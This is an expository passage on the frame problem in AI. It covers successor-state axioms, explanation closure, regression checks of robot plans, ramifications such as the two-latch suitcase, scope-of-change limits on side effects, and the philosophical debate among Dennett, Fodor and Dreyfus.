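If *x* was whole before action *a* and broken after it, then either *x* was fragile and *a* was the act of dropping it, or *a* was the explosion of a bomb next to *x*. If *x* was broken before *a* and whole after it, then *a* was a repair of *x*.

Formulas like these are older than Reiter's paper. Haas (1987), in *The Case for Domain-Specific Frame Axioms*, proposed them for a world with one agent. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, named them *explanation closure* axioms because each lists every possible explanation for a change. In Schubert's example, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it, so the robot still holds the object after any other action, such as walking or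 painting.

With a frame axiom, we use the action that happened to infer that a fact did not change, whereas with closure we infer this from the absence of any action that could have changed it. Schubert pointed out that the difference matters when two actions can happen at the same time. If a robot can drop a box while walking, the frame axiom that walking leaves the box in its hand is false, but the closure axiom that the robot loses only what it puts down or drops is still true.

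The effect axioms and the closure axioms combine into one biconditional:

```
broken(x, result(a, s))  ↔
        (∃b  a = explode(b) ∧ nextTo(b, x, s))
     ∨  (∃r  a = drop(r, x) ∧ fragile(x))
     ∨  (broken(x, s) ∧ ¬∃r  a = repair(r, x))
```

An object is broken after an action if and only if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

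To see that this follows, suppose *x* is broken after *a*. If it was whole before, then by closure *a* was one of the breaking actions. If it was broken before, *a* cannot have been a repair, because a repair would have left it whole. Conversely, by the effect axioms, *x* is broken after a breaking action, and by closure, a broken *x* stays broken unless *a* repairs it.

The derivation also relies on two smaller assumptions. The first is that different names stand for different actions. Otherwise *paint(r, x)* might be another name for *drop(r, x)*, and we could not rule out that painting breaks things. The second is that no action both breaks and mends the same object in the same situation.

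If we replace *a* with an action the axiom doesn't mention, such as opening a door, the only condition left is *broken(x, s)*. The vase is therefore broken after the action if and only if it was broken before. This is the law of inertia for this fluent, proved in classical logic.

The same construction solves the Yale shooting example. A gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded when the shot comes, and Fred dies. There is no need to rank the histories, because the designer has ruled out in advance that waiting unloads guns. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, applied closure to about a dozen such problems, including the shooting.

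### Counting again

Brachman and Levesque put the number of frame axioms at about 2*AF* for *A* actions and *F* fluents. This is twice McCarthy and Hayes's figure, because each pair of action and fluent needs one axiom to keep the fluent true and another to keep it false. With 100 actions and 100 fluents, the designer would need about 20,000 axioms.

Reiter's scheme has one successor-state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, stating when the action is possible. For example, a robot can repair an object if and only if the object is broken and the robot has glue. That makes *A* + *F* axioms, or 200. The designer would have needed the precondition axioms anyway, so the 100 successor-state axioms replace all 20,000 frame axioms and the effect axioms. This count omits the axioms which state that different names refer to different actions. There are 4,950 of these,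 one for each pair of names, but a program can generate them from the list of names.

Having only 200 axioms would help little if each one were several pages long. The length of a successor-state axiom grows with the number of actions that affect its fluent. The household robot described earlier had 50 actions that changed four fluents each, which makes 200 effects spread over 200 fluents. Its successor-state axioms would therefore average one effect clause each, plus the clause for persistence.

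Now suppose that each of 100 actions can change half of the 100 fluents under some condition. There are still only 100 successor-state axioms, but they contain 5,000 effect clauses in total, and the designer has to think about every one. Even in ordinary domains, many actions can change the same fluent. For example, almost everything a robot does runs down its battery charge.

Schubert thought such cases were unusual but doubted that anyone could prove it, because the claim depends on what counts as a "natural" description of a domain. He argued from examples. The effect axioms must already be far fewer than *mn*, or McCarthy and Hayes would have had little reason to complain about frame axioms. Closure roughly changes each "if" in the effect axioms to "if and only if", so it adds only in proportion to them. He also suspected that people could not intuitively understand a domain in which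 changes had no short list of causes.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Suppose a demolition robot *R* has to explode a bomb *B* that is in a room next to a fragile vase, and the vase's owner wants it kept whole. *R* plans to take the vase away and then explode the bomb. We can check the plan by *regression*, which works backwards. At each step, we replace a statement about the situation after an action with an equivalent statement about the situation before it, until we reach a statement about the starting situation.

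Whether the vase is next to the bomb can change, so that fluent needs a successor-state axiom too. If we assume that nobody moves the bomb itself, this one will do:

```
nextTo(b, x, result(a, s))  ↔
        (∃r  a = putBeside(r, x, b))
     ∨  (nextTo(b, x, s) ∧ ¬∃r  a = takeAway(r, x))
```

Let *s1* be the situation after *R* takes the vase away, and *s2* the situation after the explosion. Then:

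```
broken(vase, s2)
    ↔  nextTo(B, vase, s1) ∨ broken(vase, s1)
    ↔  broken(vase, s1)
    ↔  broken(vase, s0)
```

Substituting *explode(B)* into the axiom for *broken* gives the first line. An explosion is not a dropping or a repair, so the condition reduces to the vase being next to the bomb or already broken. *R* has just taken the vase away, so by the axiom for *nextTo* it is not next to the bomb in *s1*, which leaves only the case where it was already broken. Taking a vase away neither breaks nor mends it, which gives the last line. The vase is broken at the end if and only if it was broken at the start, so the plan is safe.

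If *R* explodes the bomb first and takes the vase away afterwards, the result is different:

```
broken(vase, s2)
    ↔  broken(vase, s1)
    ↔  nextTo(B, vase, s0) ∨ broken(vase, s0)
```

The vase was next to the bomb at the start, so this plan would break it, and *R* can reject the plan before taking any action.

Regression also shows what we would need to find out. If the plan includes dropping the vase and nobody knows whether it is fragile, the question of whether it ends up broken reduces to *fragile(vase)* ∨ *broken(vase, s0)*, and the axioms don't settle the answer. Anyone protecting the vase should want the outcome left open. As Schubert pointed out, minimising abnormality gives a worse answer. Since nothing forces the vase to break, we would conclude that it survives the fall and is therefore not fragile.

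If *R* drops the vase and then glues it together, regression shows that the vase is not broken at the end, whatever its condition was at the start. To detect the fall, the owner would have to check every situation along the way. The owner should also check each action's preconditions, since *R* cannot repair the vase without glue.

The subtitle of Reiter's paper also includes "a completeness result for goal regression". Completeness here means that goal regression finds every answer that follows from the axioms. It does not guarantee that the designer has listed every cause.

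### Writing non-effects and computing them

A frame condition usually protects much more than one vase. Suppose there are 100 fluents, three of which are in the scope of change, and a plan has 50 steps. To carry each of the other 97 fluents back through every step, a program has to apply a successor-state axiom at least 4,850 times, nearly always finding that the step left the fluent unchanged.

Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, split the frame problem in two. The *representational* frame problem is the effort of writing down what actions leave unchanged, and the *inferential* frame problem is the effort of computing what stays unchanged. He considered successor-state axioms an excellent solution to the representational problem, but wrote that "nothing seems gained" on the inferential side, because the program must still take each fluent through each intermediate situation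 separately.

Schubert had already found a shortcut for some fluents. He called the STRIPS update rule the "sleeping dog" strategy. His version records a fluent's value when an action changes it, and looks up the most recent record when the value is needed. He considered a simplified world where a robot stays in one place, and proved that looking up what the robot is holding gives exactly the answers that follow from the closure axioms, provided each action's preconditions are provable. So in this case, classical logic justifies the STRIPS procedure, which had seemed to lie outside logic.

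A more general approach is the *fluent calculus*, a language that treats the whole state as a single term. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, showed how to derive its axioms mechanically from effect axioms. In this notation, we might describe the start of a different errand as follows:

```
State(s0) = holding(R, vase) ∘ on(cup, table) ∘ z
```

The sign ∘ joins fluents in any order, and *z* stands for everything else that is true, whether or not anyone knows what it is. For dropping a fragile, unbroken object that the robot holds, the *state update axiom* is:

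```
State(result(drop(r, x), s)) ∘ holding(r, x)  =  State(s) ∘ broken(x)
```

If we add *holding* to the state after the drop, we get the state before the drop with *broken* added. So dropping the vase in *s0* results in:

```
State(s1) = on(cup, table) ∘ z ∘ broken(vase)
```

One step carries over the cup and all of *z*. The calculation resembles the one in STRIPS, but STRIPS treats a fluent missing from the description as false, whereas the program here can update a state that is only partly specified.

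A state update axiom has to cover the entire change an action causes, so an action with several conditional effects needs a separate axiom for each combination of them. In the worst case, ten conditional effects require 1,024 axioms. Thielscher found this acceptable as long as actions have few effects.

An exploding bomb is a harder case because it destroys whatever is nearby, which the designer cannot list in advance. The update axiom can then only describe the set of changes, and the program cannot use its shortcut at that step. Thielscher left open how much time the method saves in practice. It saves the most when a long plan carries many unchanged fluents, as it would with 97 protected ones.

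### Auditing the causes

The designer can also do some of the checking without looking at any particular plan. STRIPS lists each effect under an action, so to find what could break the vase, we would have to read every action's add list. A successor-state axiom groups the effects by fluent. The axiom for *broken* gives two ways a whole vase can break: someone drops it while it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it.

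If the vase is outside the scope of change, the designer can forbid *R* to drop it or explode a bomb next to it. The axiom then implies that no sequence of *R*'s remaining actions, however long, will break the vase. Regression can show this for only one plan at a time. With 97 protected fluents there are 97 axioms to go through, most of them short. People other than the designer can read them too, and an owner who knows more about vases might notice a missing cause.

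The list also helps explain an accident after it happens. Schubert remarked that people can explain familiar changes almost instantly: wet grass might be due to rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow. If the vase was whole before *R* acted and broken afterwards, the axiom leaves just two explanations to check.

But suppose *R* also washes dishes, and pouring boiling water into a cold vase cracks it. The designer described how pouring affects the water but didn't think about the glass. When we regress *broken(vase)* through the pouring, we get *broken(vase, s0)*, which is false. The axioms thus prove that the vase will survive, and *R* pours the water. An audit would not have caught the mistake, because pouring appears nowhere in the axiom for *broken*.

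The effect axioms alone would have left the vase's condition after pouring undecided, and a cautious robot could have stopped to ask. With the completeness assumption added, the designer's oversight lets the robot prove that pouring is harmless. Thielscher called this assumption fundamental to any attempt to solve the frame problem. It is hard to see how to avoid it, since a robot that never assumed its list was complete could not conclude that opening a door leaves the vase whole.

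Once someone notices the omission, the designer must add boiling water to the effect axioms and derive a new biconditional with one more clause. Keeping the old biconditional and adding a separate axiom that boiling water breaks cold vases would create a contradiction. For an unbroken, cold vase, the old biconditional implies that it will not be broken after the pouring, and the new axiom implies that it will. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. As in a non-monotonic logic, some conclusions have to be withdrawn, but here the designer withdraws them by replacing an axiom.

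In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) objected to leaving the completeness of the list of causes as an informal assumption, and gave it a formal basis in a version of circumscription that minimises in a set order. Where actions have only direct effects, this produces exactly Reiter's successor-state axioms. Her result justifies the step from the list of causes to the biconditional, but someone still has to know enough about glass to include boiling water in the list.

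### Why only "sometimes"

Reiter's subtitle offers "a simple solution (sometimes)". Besides a complete list of causes, the solution needs a fairly orderly world.

Successor-state axioms require an action's effects to be deterministic, because under the biconditional, the situation before an action determines whether a fluent holds after it. Nothing in the situation before a coin toss determines whether the coin lands heads, so there is no condition to write on the right-hand side.

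Schubert describes a robot that goes to stand next to one of two adjacent windows. Whether it also ends up next to the other window depends on exactly where it stops, which the model leaves out. To illustrate the risk of simply assuming that it won't, Schubert suggested imagining that the second window has its blinds open and a sniper is across the street.

With explanation closure, a designer can handle this kind of ignorance by writing a weaker axiom. In Schubert's version, the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to stand next to something that is not remote from it. This rules out its ending up next to a table at the far end of the building, but leaves open whether it ends up next to the second window. Similarly, a designer can write that a vase breaks only if someone drops it, without specifying which vases survive a fall. Reiter's biconditional would imply that any vase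 not classed as fragile survives. Under the weaker axiom, any dropped vase might break, so this axiom is often the better choice for a protected object.

As in STRIPS, actions must also happen one at a time, with nothing else happening. If a cat knocks the vase off the shelf while *R* is in the kitchen, regression through *R*'s plan will not reveal it, because the plan contains only *R*'s actions. Adding the cat's jump to the axiom for *broken* makes no difference unless somebody also adds the jump to the sequence of actions being examined. Schubert limited his claims to predictable worlds "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes".

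Finally, every change has to be a direct effect of some action. If *R* unscrews a bracket and this makes the shelf tip and the vase slide off, the effect axiom for unscrewing may still mention only the bracket. McIlraith showed how to compile laws that connect fluents into successor-state axioms, but only when the laws and effect axioms together contain no circular dependencies. Her title, too, includes "sometimes" because of this restriction.

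## The two-latch suitcase: indirect effects

A spring-loaded suitcase has two latches and opens when both are up. Latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down, and the suitcase is shut. When a robot raises latch 2, the suitcase springs open, although the effect axiom for raising latch 2 mentions only the latch. The opening is a *ramification*, an indirect effect that follows from the action's direct effect together with a law relating fluents. Lin (1995) introduced this example in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* and argued that laws about which fluents are true together are too weak to predict such effects.

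The designer could list the opening as another direct effect of raising latch 2 when latch 1 is up. That is manageable for one suitcase. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) considered a master switch shared by *n* circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. If every description of toggling the master switch has to give the complete result, the designer needs one for each combination of switch positions, or 2^(*n*+1). Ten circuits require 2,048 descriptions, and adding an eleventh means rewriting them all. If the designer instead writes rules for how each bulb depends on its two switches, each circuit needs only four, so ten circuits need 40 and an eleventh adds four more.

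### One constraint, two outcomes

A *state constraint* is a formula that is true in every possible state of the world. For the suitcase it is:

```
up1 ∧ up2 → open
```

Raising latch 2 makes *up2* true. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up on a shut suitcase, which the constraint excludes, so something else has to change too. Suppose we accept any outcome that satisfies the constraint and changes no more than it must. Two outcomes qualify:

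| | Before | Suitcase opens | Latch 1 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch 1 | up | up | down |
| Latch 2 | down | up | up |
| Suitcase | shut | open | shut |

Each outcome changes latch 2 and one other fluent, so counting the changes gives a tie.

The constraint allows the second outcome because it is logically equivalent to *up2 ∧ ¬open → ¬up1*. This formula lets us correctly infer that latch 1 is down if we see latch 2 up and the suitcase shut. But it does not follow that raising latch 2 on a shut suitcase pushes latch 1 down.

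McIlraith found the same problem in a model of a power plant. One constraint in the model is that water enters a tank called the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. When an operator turns on the pump, minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks.

In 1990 Lifschitz dealt with a similar case, a light with two switches, by separating the fluents that persist by default from those that only depend on others. The latches would go in the first group and whether the suitcase is open in the second, so latch 1 would stay up. Thielscher showed that some fluents belong in both groups. In his circuit, closing a third switch activates a relay, which pulls the second switch open. The second switch controls a bulb, so it should persist as the latches do, but it also depends on the relay. If the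 designer puts all the switches in the persistent group, the theory allows an extra outcome in which the first switch flips by itself, the relay stays off and the bulb lights.

### Giving the constraint a direction

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced the constraint with a rule that works in only one direction:

```
up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open
```

To find the possible results of an action, we guess a result and check it, much as with answer sets. Let *S* be the state before the action, *E* the action's direct effects and *T* the guess. Then *T* is a possible result if

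```
T = { L : (S ∩ T) ∪ E ⊢ L }
```

Here *S ∩ T* contains the facts that stay the same, *L* is any single fact or its negation, and ⊢ means we can derive what follows it using logic and the causal rules. So we must be able to derive exactly the state we guessed from the facts that persist and the direct effects.

If we guess that the suitcase opens, only *up1* stays the same. We start from *up1* and *up2*, and the rule gives us *open*, so the guess passes. If we guess that latch 1 drops, only *¬open* stays the same. We start from *¬open* and *up2*, but we cannot derive *¬up1* from them, so the guess fails. If we guess that only latch 2 changes, we start from *up1*, *up2* and *¬open*, and the rule produces a contradiction. This guess also fails, so the suitcase opens.

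McCain and Turner described their change as replacing "implied" with "caused" in the definition of a ramification. They also proved that replacing constraints with the corresponding rules can remove outcomes but never adds any.

In Lin's version, the suitcase is *caused* to be open when both latches are up. Grünwald remarked in an online discussion that Lin's use of the word leaves unclear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to count as caused. That's a fair question about meaning, but to write the rule, a designer only has to know which way the mechanism works, and he can find out by raising latch 2 and watching what happens.

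Thielscher asked the designer for this knowledge separately. The designer writes the ordinary constraint and lists which fluents can influence which others, and a program works out the causal rules. For the suitcase, each latch can influence whether the suitcase is open, and there are no other influences. The program considers each way of violating the constraint and each way of repairing it, and keeps the repairs that the list permits:

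```
up1 causes open if up2
up2 causes open if up1
```

It does not produce "*up2* causes *¬up1* if *¬open*", because latch 2 is not on the list as an influence on latch 1.

To predict a result, we apply the direct effect first and then the causal rules one at a time until the state satisfies the constraints. We also have to keep a record of the effects so far. Suppose a spring joins two switches so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either one should force the other open. After we apply the direct effect, both switches are closed in either case, so we need the record to determine which one must open.

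Tracing causes can also find outcomes that minimal change would miss. In another of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch powers a bulb and a relay, and the relay then cuts off the bulb. The bulb may flash before it goes out, and the flash may trigger a detector that stays on once light triggers it. The outcome with the detector on contains every change in the other outcome plus one more, so minimal change rules it out. If the detector is wired to an alarm, the owner would want the robot to consider both outcomes.

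### Compiling the rules, and where that fails

An *action language* gives the designer a few fixed forms for describing actions and causal rules, and a program turns these into the axioms that a planner uses. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, described such a program. In his language, the designer needs two lines for this part of the suitcase example:

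```
Effect(raise2, true, up2)
Causes(up1 ∧ up2, open)
```

The first is the direct effect of raising latch 2, with *true* in the place for a condition because it has none. The second is the causal rule. For each action, the program writes one formula per fluent, stating when the fluent is true afterwards. Conditions on direct effects refer to the state before the action, and conditions in causal rules refer to the state after it. For raising latch 2, with the notation simplified, the formulas are:

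```
after(up1)   ↔  before(up1)
after(up2)   ↔  true
after(open)  ↔  (after(up1) ∧ after(up2)) ∨ before(open)
```

The third is not yet a successor-state axiom, because its right-hand side refers to the state after the action. Substituting the first two lines into it removes those references:

```
after(open)  ↔  before(up1) ∨ before(open)
```

After the robot raises latch 2, the suitcase is open if and only if latch 1 was up or the suitcase was already open. The causal rule is now part of the axiom, so we can use regression as before.

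The substitution works because the suitcase depends on the latches and the latches do not depend on the suitcase. McIlraith's ban on circular dependencies guarantees this kind of order. Suppose instead that a rod joins the latches, so that either latch, when up, causes the other to be up. If the robot merely waits, the formulas are:

```
after(up1)  ↔  after(up2) ∨ before(up1)
after(up2)  ↔  after(up1) ∨ before(up2)
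```

If both latches start down, each line reduces to *after(up1) ↔ after(up2)*. This is true whether both latches stay down or both rise, each supposedly lifting the other. Lin's program treats such an effect as indeterminate and produces only the weaker implications it can still prove.

McCain and Turner's check rules out the spontaneous rise. If both latches go up during the wait, neither keeps its old position and the action has no direct effects, so we would have to derive the rise from nothing. So the cycle is a problem for this way of compiling causal rules, not for causal rules in general. Lin and Soutchanski (2011), in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited*, observed that causal approaches generally agree except when there are cycles. They added a further minimisation to Lin's theory to cover cycles, and showed that a program can sometimes compile cyclic rules too.

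Indeterminate effects cause difficulties too. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, examined the main approaches that represent causation between fluents and found that all of them fail on domains where actions have both indeterminate and indirect effects.

### When a constraint blocks the action

A constraint may make an action impossible instead of producing an indirect effect, as Lin and Reiter (1994) pointed out in *State Constraints Revisited*. McCain and Turner give a simplified version of the paper's example. The emperor of an ancient kingdom has decreed that at most one of its two blocks may be yellow at a time. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow.

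We can write the decree as a rule in two ways:

```
true ⇒ ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2)
yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ false
```

Under the first rule, painting the first block yellow makes the second block change colour. Under the second rule, the action has no possible result, so nobody can perform it. McCain and Turner preferred the second rule.

The same constraint can both produce an indirect effect and make an action impossible. Thielscher used a version of the Yale shooting example with a turkey in place of Fred, and the constraint that a walking turkey is alive. If a hunter shoots a walking turkey, it stops walking, which is an indirect effect. If he tries to entice a dead turkey to walk, the action is impossible; the constraint does not bring the turkey back to life. Both conclusions follow from one causal rule, that being dead causes the turkey not to walk.

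The designer still has to supply the direction. In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, McIlraith (1997) wrote that she had no provably correct way to sort constraints automatically. Her rule of thumb was that an "if … then" formula usually describes an indirect effect, while a formula under which certain things can't all be true usually restricts actions. But the suitcase constraint is logically equivalent to *¬(up1 ∧ up2 ∧ ¬open)*. If we wrote it that way and followed the rule of thumb, the robot couldn't raise latch 2 while latch 1 was up and the suitcase was shut. That might be correct for a suitcase whose jammed lid holds the latch down, but not for this one.

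The *qualification problem* is the problem of finding the conditions under which an action is possible or has its usual effect. Constraints supply some of these conditions, but nobody could write down all of them. In McCarthy's well-known example, turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, charge in the battery, and no potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check the tailpipe because, as with the leaking boat, they assume that nothing is in the way until they have reason to think otherwise. That assumption can cause damage when a plan relies on an action to protect something, for instance if the robot tries to shut off the water before removing a pipe, but the valve is stuck.

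### Permission to change latch 2

Suppose the owner gives the robot a scope of change that contains only the position of latch 2. Latch 1 is up, as before. The direct effect of raising latch 2 is in scope, and the opening of the suitcase is not. Whether the robot may raise the latch depends on which effects the limit covers:

```
direct effects only:   every fluent in E is in the scope
all consequences:      every fluent that differs between S and T is in the scope
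```

The first rule permits the action and the second forbids it.

A robot can obey a limit on direct effects with very little in its world model. It needs a correct effect axiom for each action, but it doesn't have to know the position of latch 1, or even that the suitcase can open. If the effects are unconditional, the designer can check every action against the scope before the robot starts work. But the robot can still indirectly cause the suitcase to open, and its contents may fall out, without breaking the rule.

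This limit also depends on how the designer described the action. If he had listed the opening as a conditional effect of raising latch 2, the same rule would forbid the action in this state. The check has to use the original description, because once Lin's program has compiled the rules, both the opening and the latch's new position are listed as effects of raising latch 2. A more detailed model also changes which effects count as direct. If it includes the robot's motor, the direct effect of the command is that the motor turns, and the latch's movement becomes a ramification. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines direct effects differently, by holding constant all the variables between a cause and its effect, but what counts as direct still depends on which of those variables the model includes.

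A limit on all consequences catches the opening, but it requires a complete set of causal rules and enough knowledge of the starting state. If the rule connecting the latches to the suitcase is missing, the model predicts by the law of inertia that the suitcase stays shut, and the plan passes. The compiled axiom reduces what the robot has to know about the starting state to whether latch 1 is up and the suitcase is shut. If the robot can't see latch 1, it should leave latch 2 alone or ask.

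The rules must also have the right direction. Suppose the owner extends the scope to include whether the suitcase is open. Raising latch 2 is now acceptable, since only latch 2 and the suitcase will change. But a robot that reasons with the bare constraint also considers the outcome in which latch 1 drops, which is out of scope. If it requires every possible outcome to stay within the scope, it will refuse a job it could do safely.

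Consequences also have to stop counting at some point. Thielscher imagined someone flipping a switch that turns off a light. Another person then walks into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He suggested, as an informal guide, that a single step should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene, for example by catching the chair. This is a sensible way to divide a prediction into steps, but it is too early a cutoff for a limit on an agent's effects. The television's owner would still blame a robot that flipped the switch, even if somebody could have caught the chair.

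Even with a perfect model, a short scope combined with a limit on all consequences may forbid nearly everything. Raising a latch makes a click and moves the robot's arm. If the model has fluents for these, the owner must include them in the scope or the robot can't raise the latch. He may also have wanted the suitcase open, since that is the usual reason to raise a latch. The stricter rule is better for anything he would mind losing, provided he also lists the consequences he will accept.

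### Refraining, or changing something else

The owner might instead write the limit as a constraint on states, that the latches must never both be up:

```
¬(up1 ∧ up2)
```

The robot's job is still to raise latch 2. It can keep the formula true by leaving latch 2 down, which leaves the job undone, or by lowering latch 1 before raising latch 2. The formula treats the two latches alike, so it gives no reason to prefer either course.

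McCain and Turner's two ways of writing the emperor's decree do not settle this either. In the first form, the rule would lead the robot to predict that latch 1 drops when it raises latch 2. This confuses a requirement with a prediction, because latch 1 would actually stay up and the suitcase would open. In the second form, raising latch 2 is impossible while latch 1 is up. Instead of refraining, a planner will look for a way to make the action possible, and lowering latch 1 does that. Likewise, the painter in the emperor's kingdom could paint the second block blue and then paint the first one yellow. He would have obeyed the decree, but the owner of the second block might not have wanted it repainted.

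It is physically possible to paint both blocks yellow, and someone may do it. A model that treats this forbidden state as impossible also cannot predict what would happen next.

The owner can settle this by specifying which fluents may change to satisfy the constraint. If the scope of change contains only latch 2, the robot may not lower latch 1, so it has to leave latch 2 down. Lowering latch 1 temporarily would not help, because raising it again while latch 2 is up would open the suitcase.

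The two kinds of limit also differ when someone has raised both latches before the robot arrives. The constraint is then false, which gives the robot a reason to lower one of them but doesn't determine which one. The frame condition that everything except latch 2 must stay as it was gives the robot no reason to lower either.

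## Dennett's robots and Fodor's fridge: relevance and the choice of vocabulary

A robot with good causal rules can work out what follows from raising a latch, but it can also derive many consequences that don't matter. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a robot could find the ones that matter, and he told a story about three robots to show why this is hard.

### Three robots and a bomb

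The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its database but does not infer that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

R1 missed a ramification, and a designer can supply the missing step with one causal rule, that whatever is on the wagon goes where the wagon goes:

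```
on(x, wagon) ∧ in(wagon, y) ⇒ in(x, y)
```

R1's designers then built R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans before acting. The bomb exploded while R1D1 was still making deductions. It had just proved that pulling the wagon out would not change the colour of the walls, and was starting to prove that the wheels would turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Its conclusions were correct, but any set of premises has infinitely many consequences, so it could have gone on forever.

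The designers then gave R2D1 a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. The robot sat outside the room, and when they shouted at it to do something, it replied that it was busy ignoring thousands of implications it had found to be irrelevant. The bomb went off again. R2D1 has to derive an implication before rejecting it, so the sorting adds to the work. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on why axioms about relevance don't help. A deductive system with such axioms still derives all the unwanted theorems, and also derives statements that they are irrelevant.

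Regression, the method of checking a plan backwards, avoids the irrelevant deductions that R1D1 made. To find out whether the bomb will be in the corridor after the robot pulls the wagon there, we ask whether the bomb is on the wagon now. That takes one step and doesn't involve the colour of the walls. But someone has to ask about the bomb first, and regression doesn't help choose which questions to ask. Dennett wanted a robot that ignores most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part, without going through everything to choose it.

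Better knowledge would not be enough either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns probability 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 can't tell that from the probabilities. This is a good reply to James Fetzer, who argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about the future. R1D1's beliefs about the future are all justified in this example, but it still has to work out which one is relevant.

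### When to stop thinking

In 1983, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program decides which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the *epistemological frame problem* grows from this question. A robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only when it has revised every belief that its action made false. The difficulty is knowing when it has found them all, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

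McDermott replied that a program need not look at everything. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it updates its records of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains, and leaves the rest of its database alone. It doesn't check whether there was a spoon in the cup, because spoons are irrelevant to its goal. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, the name Schubert also used for the STRIPS rule. If there was a spoon, its recorded position is now wrong, but McDermott pointed out that people make such mistakes too. A novice at chess can see the whole board and still overlook the reply that loses the game.

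Fodor answered that we may excuse a robot for stopping early because people make mistakes too, but its designer still has to decide where it should stop. That requires a rule for what to check, which is the same as a rule for what is relevant, and finding that rule was the original problem. Fodor doubted that anyone could write it in advance, because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on a decision, just as any observation may bear on a scientific theory.

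The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, added that relevance depends on context. Gryz (2013) illustrates this in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* by varying Dennett's story. If the battery is on the floor, it doesn't matter that the bomb is on the wagon. If it is −100 °C outside the room, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot can safely pull the wagon out, so its safety depends on a fact that nobody had thought about. The robot therefore has to recognise its context first. But to do that, it must already have picked out the relevant features, which requires a broader context, and so on without end.

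This regress stops if the designer has fixed the list of fluents. A robot with a frame condition on 97 fluents can check all 97 and then stop, though the check may be slow. Dreyfus could fairly reply that AI's successes had come in narrow settings like this, where someone had decided beforehand what could matter. In a real kitchen, the robot would still have no way to tell whether the 97 fluents included everything the owner cared about.

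*Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* gives a different reply to Fodor. It argues that he relies on a standard of rationality no reasoner could meet, and that we should replace it with an achievable one. This seems right if the aim is to explain how people think, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to limit side effects. McDermott's robot uses its goal to decide what to look at, so it is likely to miss side effects. If the owner keeps a silver spoon in that cup, the robot carries off the spoon too, but its records still place the spoon in the cupboard. A frame condition protecting the spoon's position would therefore appear to be satisfied.

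Dennett suspected that people avoid trouble more by remembering cautionary tales and checking their progress often than by planning well. Checking helps with a misplaced spoon, because the robot can put it back, but it would not have helped R1, whose mistake could not be undone.

### Whether anyone has solved it

Part of the disagreement is about the name. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow question about logic and liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one. He agreed with McDermott that formalising non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. That conclusion was premature, since Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting example the following year. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, wrote more bluntly that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch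 of bananas".

The philosopher Seager reports general agreement that the classic problem has since been solved, because several logical formalisms now avoid or at least tame the multitude of frame axioms. Gryz suspects that researchers gave up on logic instead, and asks where the thinking machines are that the problem had supposedly prevented. His argument is weak, since other obstacles could have prevented them too. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) makes the better argument that Reiter's solution replaces the frame axioms with "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, such as the assumption that we know all the possible causes of an effect. This assumption fails for the vase that cracks under boiling water.

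Logicians have probably solved the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, provided they have a complete list of actions' effects. Philosophers disagree about what to do about the wider problem, which includes how anyone could know that the list is complete. Dreyfus thought it was a pseudo-problem that came from the mistaken idea that intelligence consists of manipulating stored facts. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, argues that it is insoluble as usually stated, because computation depends on the form of symbols and not on their meaning. She is still optimistic about building agents that use relevant information, if researchers study how computation, body and environment work together. Dennett thought that everyone had the problem, including people who never build robots, because humans do ignore the right things and nobody could explain how.

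### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor also attacked the law of inertia. People justify it by observing that most things stay the same when somebody acts, and in 1987 he asked which facts they were counting. He defined a new property: a particle is a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if his fridge is on then. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so if these count as changes, he has changed an astronomical number of facts.

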